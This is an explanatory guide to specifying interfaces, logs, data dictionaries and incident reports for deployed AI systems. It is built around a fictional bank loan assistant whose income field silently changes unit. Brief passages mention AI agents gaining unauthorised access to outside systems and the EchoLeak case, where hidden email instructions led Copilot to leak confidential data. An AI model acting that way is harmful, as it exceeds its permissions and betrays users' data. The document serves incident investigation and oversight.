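# How to specify interfaces, logs and incident reports for deployed AI systems

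## What is being specified, and for whom

A deployed AI system exchanges data with other software and with people, leaves records of what it did, and sometimes contributes to harm that the company using it must explain to a customer, a court or a public authority. A specification states in advance which data the system may exchange and in what form, what it must record while it runs, and what a report must contain after something goes wrong.

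Aviation, healthcare and industrial plants have formal reporting systems that collect detailed data on accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how investigators use the data to review single cases and to find patterns across many. The practice is young for AI, and AI systems have become harder to describe. Many are now agents, in which a model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through other software. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) take those incidents as a sign that agents need systematic description. Their paper, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, draws on 23 experts to work out what reports about compromised agents need.

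### The parts of an AI system

"AI" can mean a model or a system, and people who write specifications have to distinguish the two. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how others distinguish them. They found that the distinction was blurred, and they found far more definitions of systems than of models. For present-day AI, they propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) and an architecture (the arrangement in which a computer combines them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

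The capacity to act lies in the system rather than the model, as Sun and colleagues put it, and this matters to anyone who wants to control or record what an AI system does. A model that plays a video game, for example, outputs a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move. In a Chinese case that they recount, a court held the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat responsible for obscene output because the components around the model had elicited it. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, models likewise "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission adds, in its FAQ on the Act, that an agent will typically count as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface.

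These definitions leave out people, which is a mistake when the purpose is to keep records. If a clerk has to approve each decision, a record without that approval is missing a step that helped produce the outcome. It is therefore better to define an AI system as a model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and the people who operate it.

Ordinary software connects the model to everything else. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and the results of those actions back into inputs, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. Ezell and colleagues use "scaffolding" for both, so two incident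 reports that list "the scaffold" as the cause may be referring to different code.

### One loan application, step by step

Take a constructed case. No such bank exists, and the figures and dates are fictitious. A bank builds a loan assistant on a vendor's model and uses it for 400 applications each working day. The bank is therefore both the provider of the assistant (the party that builds a system or puts it on the market) and its deployer (the party that uses it in its own work), while the vendor provides only the model. For an applicant who earns 36,000 euros a year, a run goes like this:

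1. The bank's software sends the model its instructions and the application. This is a model call. The model returns a structured request for the applicant's file.
2. The software carries out the request and gets a record back from the file service, with the entry "income: 36000". This is a retrieval.
3. The software adds the record to the model's input and calls the model again. The model now writes a request to a scoring service, with the income and some other figures filled in. This is a tool call: the model emits a structured payload and a tool executes it, in the description that *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives.
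4. The score comes back, and a third model call produces a draft decision.
5. A clerk reads the draft and confirms it. This is the human approval, and until it happens the decision has no effect.

The series of steps is short and nearly fixed, so one could argue about whether the assistant is an agent. The same steps need recording either way.

On 1 March 2028 the file service changes the field "income" from euros a year to euros a month, without renaming it. The same applicant's record now holds 3,000. No error message appears, because a number has arrived where the software expects a number. The model copies it into the request, the scoring service calculates a perfectly good score for somebody who earns 3,000 euros a year, the draft recommends refusal, and a clerk confirms it. On the morning of 15 March a clerk notices. By then ten working days have passed, 4,000 applications have gone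 through, and the bank has wrongly refused 180 people. (Income is one figure among several in the score. For the other 3,820 applicants the error did not change the outcome.)

Pustozerova and colleagues observe that an incident can arise from the interaction between an agent's components even when each component performs as expected. The loan case is a simple example, in which it is hard to point to a broken part. The file service returned a correct monthly income, and the scoring service did its calculation. The fault lay in what each service assumed about the number passed between them.

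It would be unfair to blame the clerks too harshly, because one person confirming all 400 drafts in an eight-hour day would have only 72 seconds for each. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls the likely result "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex. It proposes rules that block dangerous actions and automatically allow low-risk ones, so that a person reviews only the rest. That would probably not help the bank, since a loan decision is neither forbidden nor low-risk, and a clerk would still have to review every draft.

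Still, a person caught the error, which is common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A specification that provides only for automatic alarms would leave no way to report what the clerk noticed.

### Interface, log and report

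An interface is a boundary across which two components exchange data or requests under stated rules. The loan assistant's four important interfaces are with the model, the file service, the scoring service and the clerk's screen. A log is the time-ordered record of events that a system writes while it runs. Each event is a single occurrence, such as a model call, a tool call or an approval. An incident report is an account of an event in which the system contributed to harm, written afterwards for someone who was not there.

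Interfaces, logs and incident reports are closely connected. Ezell and colleagues define an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, and they want one for every component, including the software around the model. Inputs and outputs are what crosses an interface, so the log misses whatever happens in between unless an engineer deliberately exposes it, for example by saving the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Ezell and colleagues illustrate a gap with an agent that works in a web browser and whose log consists of browser snapshots. If the user agreed to a website's data collection policy in an earlier session, the snapshots may not show it.

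The contents of a log also depend on how the interface describes user actions. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between recording that a user clicked on a certain region of a page and recording that the user clicked the approve button. The first entry is accurate but nearly useless to an auditor who wants to know whether the clerk approved draft 212 or closed a window.

The income field is the worst example of this. Suppose the bank had logged every reply from the file service in full. The entry for the applicant above would read "income: 3000". It would be accurate and untampered with, but an investigator could not tell from it whether the applicant earns 3,000 euros a year or 36,000, because the reply included no unit. The investigator would have to infer the change of unit from the log as a whole, where incomes drop to a twelfth overnight on 1 March. That is possible because the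 error affected every applicant. If the file service had changed the unit for only one branch, the drop would be much harder to see.

Besides reading logs, investigators interview people, read emails and rerun the system, and a report on the loan case would draw on the clerk's account. But a faithful rerun requires the model's complete inputs, the exact version and the settings of the day, as Ezell and colleagues note, and those also have to come from records. When queried again, the file service returns the monthly figure on 15 March and the yearly figure after a repair, but neither answer proves what the assistant received on 6 March. Pustozerova and colleagues take the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to mean that nobody can reconstruct the information about an incident only in retrospect.

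EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an email with hidden instructions could lead it to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues tried to establish the causes from public sources and could not. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway, and each failure calls for a different repair. To tell which happened, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, the outputs and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

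The loan assistant also has no single log that covers the whole run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that the deployer's log may be better for seeing how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the tool provider's log for seeing the effects of the tool itself. Here the file service's records might contain the change of 1 March and the bank's would contain the odd incomes, so somebody has to compare the two. Sidhu and colleagues say that the signals of AI incidents are generally scattered across firms in this way.

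Data flows from interface to log to report, but designers have to work in the opposite order. They start with what the reader of a report will want to know, then work out which log entries would provide that information, and then check whether the interfaces carry the necessary facts.

### Who reads the records

The standard IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, provides an established list of readers: users, certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the broader public. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind the draft, which is that transparency should be measurable and testable, and that different people need different amounts of it.

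The list needs some adjustment for a deployed system that makes decisions about people. It doesn't list a supervising authority separately, and it seems to count the refused applicant as part of the general public. By contrast, Article 2 of the EU's AI Act names affected persons alongside providers and deployers, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Six readers are enough to cover the loan case.

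| Reader | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the clerks and the engineers on duty) | Is the assistant working properly now, or should someone stop it? | Current values next to last week's |
| Deployer (the bank) | Which of the 4,000 applications must we reopen? | The income received and the decision, for each application |
| Auditor | Did the bank keep to its own rules, including the clerk's check? | Each approval, its time, and what the screen showed |
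| Regulator | How many people, how badly, since when, and could it happen elsewhere? | Counts, dates, and the exact system and model version |
| Accident investigator | At which step did it go wrong, and why did nothing catch it? | Inputs and outputs of every component |
| Affected person | Why did you refuse me, and what will you do about it? | That person's own record, in plain language |

The investigator wants nearly everything in the log, but the applicants it describes have good reason to want most of it kept private. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that a report include redacted logs and that the developer or deployer keep the complete ones for investigators who request them. Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the evidence a system must log from the information a report discloses, partly because an attacker could cause an incident at a firm solely to force its secrets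 out through the mandatory report.

Frameworks also differ on what a report is for. Sidhu and colleagues compared them and found that some require enough information to analyse causes, while others require only enough to identify incidents that deserve a closer look. The bank can fill in the second kind of report on 15 March, but for the first kind it needs records that it should have started keeping before 1 March.

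### The part without a definition

Even a bank that had done all this well would have no definition for what happened inside the vendor's model between the input that contained 3,000 and the draft that recommended refusal. "Income" can be defined as "gross income, euros per year". Someone can then establish that the file service departed from that definition and correct either one, and anybody can check a value against it. No designer specified a field, with permitted values and a unit, for what the model "took the applicant to be", whether very poor or perhaps a student. If some pattern of internal activity played that part, training produced it, and it has no definition to look up or correct. Pustozerova and colleagues remark that people can neither observe critical changes in the internal state of most AI systems nor interpret them in real time. The chain of thought is not a reliable substitute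 because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, it does not always match the reasoning that led to the output. Reid and colleagues define their terms by outputs instead. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs one would associate with planning if they came from a human. That is a sensible rule for a log, which can record outputs, but a refused applicant who asks what the bank's system took them for is asking what happened inside the model.

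## Deriving requirements from the system's life cycle and its hazards

Designers who start from an investigator's questions must work them out before anything goes wrong. Systems engineering, the discipline of planning a complex system as a whole from first idea to disposal, has methods for this, as well as rules for wording the resulting requirements and keeping them current when the system changes.

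### Three standards

ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which engineers call ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, divides the work on any human-made system into 30 processes, 14 of them technical. The technical processes run from analysing the business need, through requirements and design, to verification (checking that the system meets its requirements), validation (checking that it meets its users' needs), operation, maintenance and disposal. The standard does not prescribe a development method or document formats. This second edition, published in May 2023, replaced the 2015 edition.

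ISO counts humans and data among the possible elements of a system, so the clerk can be part of the loan assistant. ISO's definition of stakeholders includes people whom a system affects for better or worse, which covers the refused applicants. It defines an incident as any anomalous or unexpected event, harmful or not, so the bank had an incident on 1 March, before it had refused anybody. "Retirement" covers partial replacement and the installation of an upgrade as well as final shutdown. Moving to a new model version therefore counts as retirement, and the bank has to keep whatever people will need to read the old logs.

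The companion standard on requirements is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018). ISO confirmed this second edition in April 2025 without revising it. The standard covers the characteristics of individual requirements and sets of requirements, their wording and attributes, the requirements work within verification and validation, and how to manage changes.

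ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (first edition, 2023), adapts the general life cycle processes to AI. It keeps some, modifies others and adds three technical ones: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Continuous validation tests the model after deployment, whereas verification tests it beforehand. The standard applies continuous validation even to models that do not learn in operation, because incoming data can drift and malfunctions can occur. A daily comparison of incomes with the previous week's would have exposed the loan error on 1 March.

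ISO/IEC 5338 is looser about requirements than traditional practice is. Requirements for an AI system may develop through cycles of prototyping and refinement, and may change during use as unforeseen situations arise. An organisation can also leave out a process that is irrelevant to its system if it justifies and documents doing so.

### From losses to unsafe actions

A hazard analysis supplies the content of the requirements. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, so it suits the loan case, in which no part broke. An analysis of how each part might break would probably have missed the income field.

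The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders are unwilling to accept. The bank's list would include at least refusing a creditworthy applicant, lending to someone who cannot repay, and letting an applicant's private data reach someone with no right to it. The privacy loss belongs on the list because the log itself can cause it.

The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions are unfavourable. For example, a decision may rest on an inaccurate figure about the applicant, or the assistant may keep issuing decisions after its figures have become inaccurate. A hazard must be something the designers can influence. An applicant who loses their job a week after the decision may default, but this is not a hazard because no design of the assistant could prevent it.

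The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, by which actions, and with what feedback. The clerk controls decisions by confirming or rejecting drafts, and the feedback is what the screen shows. The model controls the input to the scoring service, with the applicant's file and the score as feedback. The file service's engineers control the format of the records, but they get no feedback from the assistant and may not know the assistant exists. Gaps like this are obvious in a drawing but easy to miss in a parts list.

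For each control action, STPA has four ways in which it can be unsafe:

- Someone or something fails to take the action when the situation requires it. Nobody stops the assistant when refusals jump.
- The action itself is harmful in the circumstances. The model sends a monthly income to a service that expects a yearly one.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The engineers change the field before the assistant's software can handle the new unit.
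- A continuing action stops too soon or lasts too long. The bank pauses the assistant, then restarts it before anyone has repaired the field.

The next step in STPA would normally be to derive design constraints, for example that the assistant must withhold any figure whose unit it cannot establish. The bank should adopt that constraint, which would have prevented the incident, but an investigator will still need evidence if the constraint fails.

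### From unsafe actions to log entries

Specification writers can decide what to log about an unsafe action by listing the possible explanations for it and working out what evidence would tell them apart. Suppose the scoring service received an income of 3,000. The applicant may really earn 3,000 euros a year, the file service may have returned a monthly figure, the model may have received 36,000 and divided it by twelve, or the scoring service may have changed the unit it expects.

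An investigator can compare the value received with the value sent to find out whether the model altered it. The unit shows whether a low figure means a very poor applicant or is just a monthly amount. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields a record has and which values they may take, and its version helps to date a change on either side. The fourth field is the source of the figure. Without any one of these fields, some explanation would be hard to rule out.

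The table traces four requirements from hazard to test. The first three rows concern a decision based on a wrong figure, and the last concerns an assistant that keeps using wrong figures. In all four rows, the loss is a wrongful refusal or a bad loan.

| Unsafe action | Investigator's question | Event and fields to log | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sends a monthly income as a yearly one | Which figure went out, in what unit, and from where? | Tool call: value, unit, source, schema version | Run 50 applications with known figures, five of them without a unit, and compare the log with what the scoring service received |
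| Engineers change a field that the assistant still reads in the old way | When did the replies change? | Retrieval: full reply, schema version, time | Change one field in a test copy; a colleague who does not know which one must find the first affected entry |
| The clerk confirms a draft that rests on a wrong figure | What did the screen show, and for how long? | Human approval: draft version, figures shown, times of opening and confirming | Confirm ten drafts beside an observer and compare the log with the observer's notes |
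| Nobody stops the assistant | When could someone have noticed? | Daily summary: median income, number of refusals, alerts and their recipients | Replay a day with every income divided by twelve; the alert must appear the same day |

Two of these fields, the unit and the schema version, are harder to fill correctly than they look. If the file service's reply contains no unit, a programmer might have the software log "euros per year" because everybody assumes it. The log would then contain a false statement for ten working days, which would mislead the investigator more than a blank would. The entry has to record the unit as the reply gave it, or else "unit not stated". Five of the fifty test applications lack a unit for this reason. The schema version only helps if the file service's engineers raise it when they change a meaning, so a requirement on the log leads to a requirement on the interface.

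The source is the other difficult field. When the model writes "3000" in a request, the surrounding software receives the number but not where the model got it. The bank could ask the model to name the source, but the model might name the wrong one. A better design is for the model to send a reference, such as "income field of file 8841", and for ordinary software to look up the figure and insert it. The log then records the source reliably, and the model cannot miscopy the number.

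A list like this tends to grow, and each added field exposes the applicants a little more. To prune requirements, NASA asks, "What is the worst that could happen if the requirement was not included?" The scoring entry can probably omit the applicant's address, since the application number is enough. The full reply in the retrieval entry is harder to trim. For an ordinary program, one could log only the fields it uses, but a language model takes in the whole record, and any part of it might affect the draft. Either the full reply stays in the log, under restricted access, or the file service returns less of the record.

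### Wording the requirement

The requirement in the first row of the table could read: "For each figure sent to the scoring service, the log shall give value, unit, source and schema version." This is a decent sentence, but it still has faults by professional standards. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists nine characteristics of a well-formed requirement (including necessary, unambiguous, singular, feasible and verifiable) and 42 rules for achieving them.

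INCOSE wants the responsible entity as the subject of an active verb. The sentence names the log instead, so it doesn't specify whose code must write the entry. "Source" needs a definition in a glossary or data dictionary, because it could mean the file service, the field or the payslip behind the field. INCOSE's rules also favour a single thought per requirement and discourage "and". Four separate requirements would give four separate test results, so a missing unit would be reported even if the other three fields were correct, but they would also quadruple the paperwork. A reasonable compromise is to define one record with four mandatory fields in the data dictionary and report a test result for each field.

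"Each" is the word INCOSE recommends for universal statements, but INCOSE also warns against unachievable absolutes such as 100% reliability. Disks fill up and networks fail, and on such a day the assistant cannot log each figure. A second requirement can deal with that case. The pair might then read:

> For each figure in a scoring request, the Assistant shall log one Figure Record, as defined in the Data Dictionary. If the Log Store fails to confirm a Figure Record, the Assistant shall withhold the scoring request and pass the application to a clerk.

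The reason for a requirement should be recorded beside the requirement's text, not within it. In *System Requirements Definition*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan recommend attaching attributes to each requirement, including its rationale, a trace to its source, its owner and the criteria for successful verification. For the Figure Record, the trace leads to the first row of the table, and the criterion is that all fifty test entries match. Katz and colleagues also describe the convention of writing "to be determined" in place of a value that isn't yet known and assigning someone to settle it. The bank could do this with the retention period until its lawyers have answered.

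### Which changes reopen the specification

All of this describes the assistant as it was on the day of the analysis. Configuration management is the practice of controlling later changes. *Configuration Management* (Madachy, Snoderly and colleagues) points out that unmanaged changes can cause problems that persist through the whole life cycle. The main tool for controlling changes is the baseline, which *Configuration Baselines* (Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues) defines as a formally approved snapshot that guides and controls later changes. For the loan assistant, a baseline would include the model version, the full text of the instructions, the tool schemas, the filter settings, the data dictionary and the layout of the clerk's screen.

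IEEE's *Configuration Management* adds status accounting, the record of what changed, who changed it and which items the change affected. An organisation that keeps this record can reconstruct which version of each component was present at any time. If every log entry also includes the baseline's identifier, an investigator can trace a refusal on 6 March to the exact configuration that produced it.

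It makes sense to distinguish changes that call for new tests from changes that call for new hazard analysis, because reopening the whole specification after every edit would be so tedious that people would stop reporting edits. The traceability table helps with both kinds of change because it shows which requirements depend on the changed item. As a rule, analysts should revisit the list of unsafe actions when a change gives the system a new action or gives a person less information or time.

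| Change | Always redo | Redo the hazard analysis if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | All log tests and the acceptance tests of the model | The new version can act in new ways, such as sending several tool calls at once |
| Instructions (the prompt) | Acceptance tests of the model | The edit affects which tools the model may use or what the clerk reads |
| Tool schema | Definitions of the affected fields, on both sides; tests of the tool-call and retrieval entries | The tool can now do something it could not do before |
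| Filter | A test that the log shows the input both before and after filtering | The filter can remove a fact that a decision depends on |
| Staffing or screen layout | Test of the approval entry | Clerks have less time or see fewer figures |

Under such a regime, the file service's engineers would have had to submit a request before 1 March, and anyone who followed the trace from "income" would have reached the loan assistant. This works only if the bank controls changes to the meaning of a field as well as changes to the code, because comparing field names and types would have shown no change in the income field.

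The vendor can also replace the model without the bank changing anything. ISO allows for different organisations owning different stages of an AI system's life. It lists monitoring during operation and correcting deviations from the required performance among the points for the supplier and acquirer to agree on. The bank should ask for an exact version identifier in every reply, notice before a replacement, and a period when both versions run so that it can test the new one.

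If the vendor refuses, the bank can run a fixed set of stored applications every night and compare the figures and recommendations with earlier results. This is more likely to catch large changes than small ones. With 200 stored applications, a new version that goes wrong in 1% of cases would show at least one error on about 87% of nights. If it goes wrong in 0.1% of cases, that falls to 18% of nights.

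The vendor eventually withdraws the old version. After that, nobody can rerun a disputed application on the model that handled it, so the log must contain enough information to settle the dispute. The bank should review its open complaints before the withdrawal date, while a rerun is still possible.

### Does a learned component fit this method?

Direct evidence that careful derivation produces better logs for AI agents is scarce. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) provides fairly close evidence, though its method starts from goals instead of hazards. The analyst maps an agent's tasks, such as executing a tool, and the qualities it should have, such as accountability or low cost, then looks for tasks that affect both. In the shop system that Yu and colleagues analysed in 2004 with an earlier version of the method, a task typically affected no more than two such qualities, whereas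 a call to a language model affects four or more, including security, cost, reliability and the ability to observe what happened.

Yu tried the method on one open-source agent framework of 192 files and 129,040 lines of code, and measured how widely the code for eleven such concerns was scattered. The analysis found both scattered and missing implementations. These findings are a good argument for placing the logging code at one point through which every tool call must pass. They are weaker evidence that the method works, because a concern counts as confirmed if its code appears in three or more modules, a low bar in a codebase of that size, and because a single framework offers no comparison with teams that worked differently.

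The paper also unintentionally shows why requirements should have tests attached. Yu derives several tasks for an audit trail, including logging tool calls with their parameters. The short code example that follows stores the time, the session, the function name and the phase of the call, but no parameters. In the loan case, it would record that the assistant called the scoring service but omit the 3,000. The example is only a sketch, and a finished version would presumably store more. But such a gap between a requirement and its code can be easy to overlook, and the test with fifty applications would reveal it on the first run.

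A more basic objection is that the method assumes the system can be divided into parts that can each be given requirements. Engineers allocate each requirement to the parts that help meet it, then write narrower requirements for those parts. A coffee maker's brewing temperature, for example, becomes one requirement on the heater and another on the sensor. Nobody can allocate "read the income correctly" to particular parameters of a language model. ISO largely concedes this in ISO/IEC 5338, which states that the behaviour of such models comes from data rather than programming and that formal tests of their correctness have inherent limits.

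The usual reply is to stop the decomposition at the model's boundary. The model becomes a single part with requirements on its inputs and outputs, and the bank accepts it statistically, much as a factory accepts a batch of screws by testing a sample. Suppose the model still copies the income itself, and the bank wants it to make errors in fewer than 0.1% of applications. If the true error rate were 0.1% and errors were independent, the chance of *n* applications in a row without an error would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So 2,995 test applications without an error, about seven and a half days of the bank's normal volume, would support the claim at 95% confidence. If the sample contained one error, the bank would need roughly 4,700 applications. A model that only just met the limit would still make about one mistake every two and a half working days.

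The reply works, but it assumes that future applications resemble the tested ones and that someone picked the right property to test. On 1 March the model would have passed with a perfect score, because it copied every 3,000 correctly. The requirement about units would have protected the applicants, and the bank could have allocated it to ordinary software that checks each record before the model receives it. Most rows in the traceability table also concern the code, screens and people around the model, and the usual methods apply to them without any statistics.

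The objection still applies to requirements about the model's reasons. The bank might want each draft to state the true reason for recommending a refusal. A tester can check whether the stated reason is consistent with the file and the score, across as many drafts as the budget allows. But because this test examines only inputs and outputs, it cannot establish whether the model's output actually depended on that reason.

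## Defining the data elements

The Figure Record requirement refers to a data dictionary that the bank has not written yet. The dictionary's entries are data elements, the smallest units of recorded data that have their own definitions. So far the bank has only the name "income", and on 1 March the file service changed what "income" stood for without changing the name.

### Concept and representation

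ISO/IEC 11179 is the international standard for metadata registries, which are databases of descriptions of data. Its general framework (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists three goals of registering a description: identifying the item, documenting its source, and monitoring whether the description serves its purpose. Part 31 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides a model of data elements.

A data element combines a data element concept with a value domain. The concept consists of an object class, which is the kind of thing that the data describe, and a property, which is a quality that all members of the class share. For example, the object class "loan applicant" and the property "gross income" form the concept "loan applicant's gross income". GRDC's *Data Element Concept*, a help page for an Australian data registry, gives "Person — date of birth" as another example. The concept doesn't contain any figures. Those come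 from the value domain, or representation, which is a set of permitted values. It can be a list ("approve", "refuse") or a rule ("whole numbers from 0 to 10 million"), and it includes a unit where one applies.

The two are kept apart because people store the same fact in different ways. The bank can register "income in euros per year" and "income in euros per month" as two elements under one concept. An engineer who looks up applicants' income will then find both and see that the figures need converting. ISO/IEC also expects a registry to show when items with the same name differ in substance, as with the income field before and after 1 March.

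Conversion is safe only between some units. ISO/IEC counts two units as equivalent if every value in one has a matching value in the other regardless of context, and if the same operations make sense on both. Fahrenheit and Celsius are equivalent by this definition. Celsius and kelvin are easy to convert but not equivalent, because 20 kelvins is twice as warm as 10 kelvins, while 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. Euros a month and euros a year should count as equivalent. Strictly speaking, euros and dollars should not, because the exchange rate depends on the day, so if the bank accepts foreign incomes, it also has to record the rate and its date.

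Even "euros a month" is ambiguous. If the file service divides annual income by twelve, the bank can multiply by twelve to recover the original figure. But if the service returns what the applicant earned last month, the concept has changed as well as the unit. A fruit picker who earns 36,000 euros between May and October would have a February income of zero, and the bank could not calculate the 36,000 from that.

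An entry also needs an identifier, a version number and a steward. The identifier is a code that is unique within the registry and doesn't depend on any language, so translators can rename the field without breaking anything. The version number rises whenever the definition changes. The steward is the person or department that is responsible for the definition and approves changes to it. The file service's engineers did not know who relied on the income field, and if it had had a steward, they could have asked.

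### Three elements in full

The entries below are for the loan assistant. The codes and limits are as fictitious as the bank.

| | Annual gross income | Model version identifier | Time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, version | APP-014, version 1 | SYS-003, version 1 | INC-006, version 1 |
| Object class | Loan applicant | Model call | Incident |
| Property | Gross income | Exact model that replied | Moment of first recognition |
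| Definition | Income before tax, from all sources, over the twelve full months before the application | The vendor's name and its code for the exact model, as returned with the reply | Earliest time at which a person told someone, or a monitor raised an alert, that the assistant might be malfunctioning |
| Type and unit | Whole number, euros per year | Text, no unit | Date and time, with offset from universal time |
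| Permitted values | 0 to 10 million; below 12,000 or above 300,000, a clerk checks the source | Any code on the vendor's published list | Between the start of the malfunction and the time of the report |
| Steward | Head of credit data | Manager of the vendor contract | Incident manager |

If the bank had required a unit with every income, the first reply on 1 March would have included "euros per month". The assistant's software would have compared this with the entry for APP-014, and the mismatch would have stopped the application before anyone refused it. This check needs only one record, but it fails if the engineers change the figures and forget to change the label.

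The plausible range is meant to catch a monthly income recorded as an annual one. An income of 36,000 euros would arrive as 3,000, well below the lower limit of 12,000, and go to a clerk. The check would miss only applicants who earn at least 144,000 euros, because a twelfth of their income is still 12,000 or more. Reducing the limit would spare the clerks some work, but a limit of 6,000 would miss everyone who earns 72,000 or more. The software shouldn't reject low figures automatically, since a student may live on 9,000 euros a year. A single flagged application therefore proves little, but the clerks would easily notice several hundred in one day.

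The log should record a model version identifier, even though a marketing name would be easier to record, because a vendor can retrain or compress a model and keep selling it under the same name. If the vendor had done so on 8 March, a log with only the product name would show the same entry on 7 and 9 March, and an investigator could not rule out that the new model had contributed to some of the 180 refusals. The bank's software must also copy the identifier from the reply instead of from its own settings, which might read "latest" and so not identify the version that was used.

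This element is accurate only if the vendor changes the code whenever it changes the model. Otherwise, the bank's log will be wrong even if nobody at the bank makes a mistake. A bank that runs the model on its own computers could instead calculate a hash, a short code derived from the model's files that changes if the files change, and would not have to rely on the vendor to report changes.

Time of detection is easy to confuse with the times of occurrence, awareness and reporting. The malfunction began on 1 March, and a clerk detected it on the morning of 15 March. The bank became aware of it when the message reached someone responsible for incidents, which could have been a day later if the message sat unread. The bank reported it when it informed someone outside. The fourteen days before detection are evidence about the bank's monitoring, while a delay between detection and awareness is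 evidence about its internal communication. If a form has one field for "date of incident", some people will enter 1 March and others 15 March, and readers won't be able to calculate how long detection took.

Whoever writes the definition must settle ambiguous cases before anyone has a stake in the answer. For example, a clerk might have wondered about a low income on 8 March but confirmed the refusal anyway. Counting that as detection would make the bank look worse, and nobody could verify the clerk's doubt. The definition in the table counts a doubt only if the person told someone. This makes the element checkable but excludes doubts that people kept to themselves.

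### Known, estimated, unknown

The clerk may remember only that it was "before the ten o'clock meeting". An entry of 09:00 would then be falsely precise, and a blank would throw away useful information. The remedy is a second field beside the value that gives its status:

- "Known" requires a value and its source, such as a log entry.
- "Estimated" requires a value, a range and the basis for it. Here that would be 09:00, between 08:00 and 10:00, from the clerk's memory.
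- "Unknown" requires the value to be blank and a reason to be present.

"None" is different because it is a value. On 15 March the bank knows that 4,000 applications have gone through but not how many refusals were wrong. The number of people harmed is "unknown" that morning, perhaps "estimated" by evening, and "known" to be 180 once the bank has rerun the applications, but it is never "none". An empty field could mean any of these, or that the question did not apply, or that somebody forgot to fill it in. In health care, HL7 FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has codes for why a value is absent, including "not asked" and "asked but unknown".

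Whether an empty field means "none" or "unknown" also affects statistics. Suppose that 60 of 100 incident reports give the number of people harmed, for a total of 120, and the other 40 leave the field empty. An analyst who treats the blanks as "none" gets an average of 1.2 people per incident, while one who leaves them out gets 2.0. Neither can tell which average is closer to the truth, because nobody recorded why the fields were empty.

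### What recorders in cars and aircraft store

Regulators of cars and aircraft have been writing such definitions for decades. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves technical data from the seconds around a crash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sets the format, most recently in *Event Data Recorders* (2026). Its tables give each element a recording interval and a sampling rate. CustomsMobile's *Data format*, a private copy of a companion table, adds range, accuracy and resolution. For example, vehicle speed must be recorded over a range of at least 0 to 200 km/h, accurate to within 1 km/h and in steps of 1 km/h, while the service brake is recorded as "on" or "off".

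The sampling rate determines which events the record can miss. At two samples a second, the rate since 2006, a car doing 100 km/h travels about 14 metres between readings, so the record can miss a brief tap on the brake. At ten a second, which NHTSA is now phasing in, the distance is less than 3 metres. For the loan assistant, the equivalent decision is when to record. The software should store the model version with every call, because the vendor could switch models partway through a day.

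NHTSA also has counterparts to the status field. If a measurement exceeds the sensor's range, the record must show when that first happened, so that a reader does not mistake the sensor's limit for the true value. Another element, "complete file recorded", is a yes or no, and a "no" means that some of the data may be missing.

Aircraft recorders cover far more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) specifies about 90 parameters for US airliners, again with range, accuracy, sampling interval and resolution. Recorders sample fast-changing parameters more often, so they record vertical acceleration eight times a second and the barometric setting once every 64 seconds. The entry for heading is closest to the loan case. A heading of 90° can refer to true or magnetic north, so it is ambiguous without its reference, just as an income of 3,000 is ambiguous without a unit.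 If the crew can select either north as the primary reference, the recorder must store which one they chose.

The resolution at which a parameter is recorded can matter as much as the choice of parameter. In *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to tighten the resolution of acceleration readings from 0.01 g to 0.004 g, after a consultant pointed out that investigators need readings fine enough to show an aeroplane bouncing over runway joints.

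### When several organisations share the elements

A recorder's readers can rely on one regulator's table, but sharing is harder when many organisations fill in the data. In US trucking, electronic logging devices record how long drivers have been on duty. The *Data Elements Dictionary* for these devices gives each element a description, purpose, source, type, range, length, format and example, and marks whether it is mandatory. This is a good template for the bank, but format rules can't catch every bad entry. The carrier's name may be any combination of 4 to 120 letters and digits, so "XXXX" is valid. The dictionary therefore provides for checking the name against the carrier's official number.

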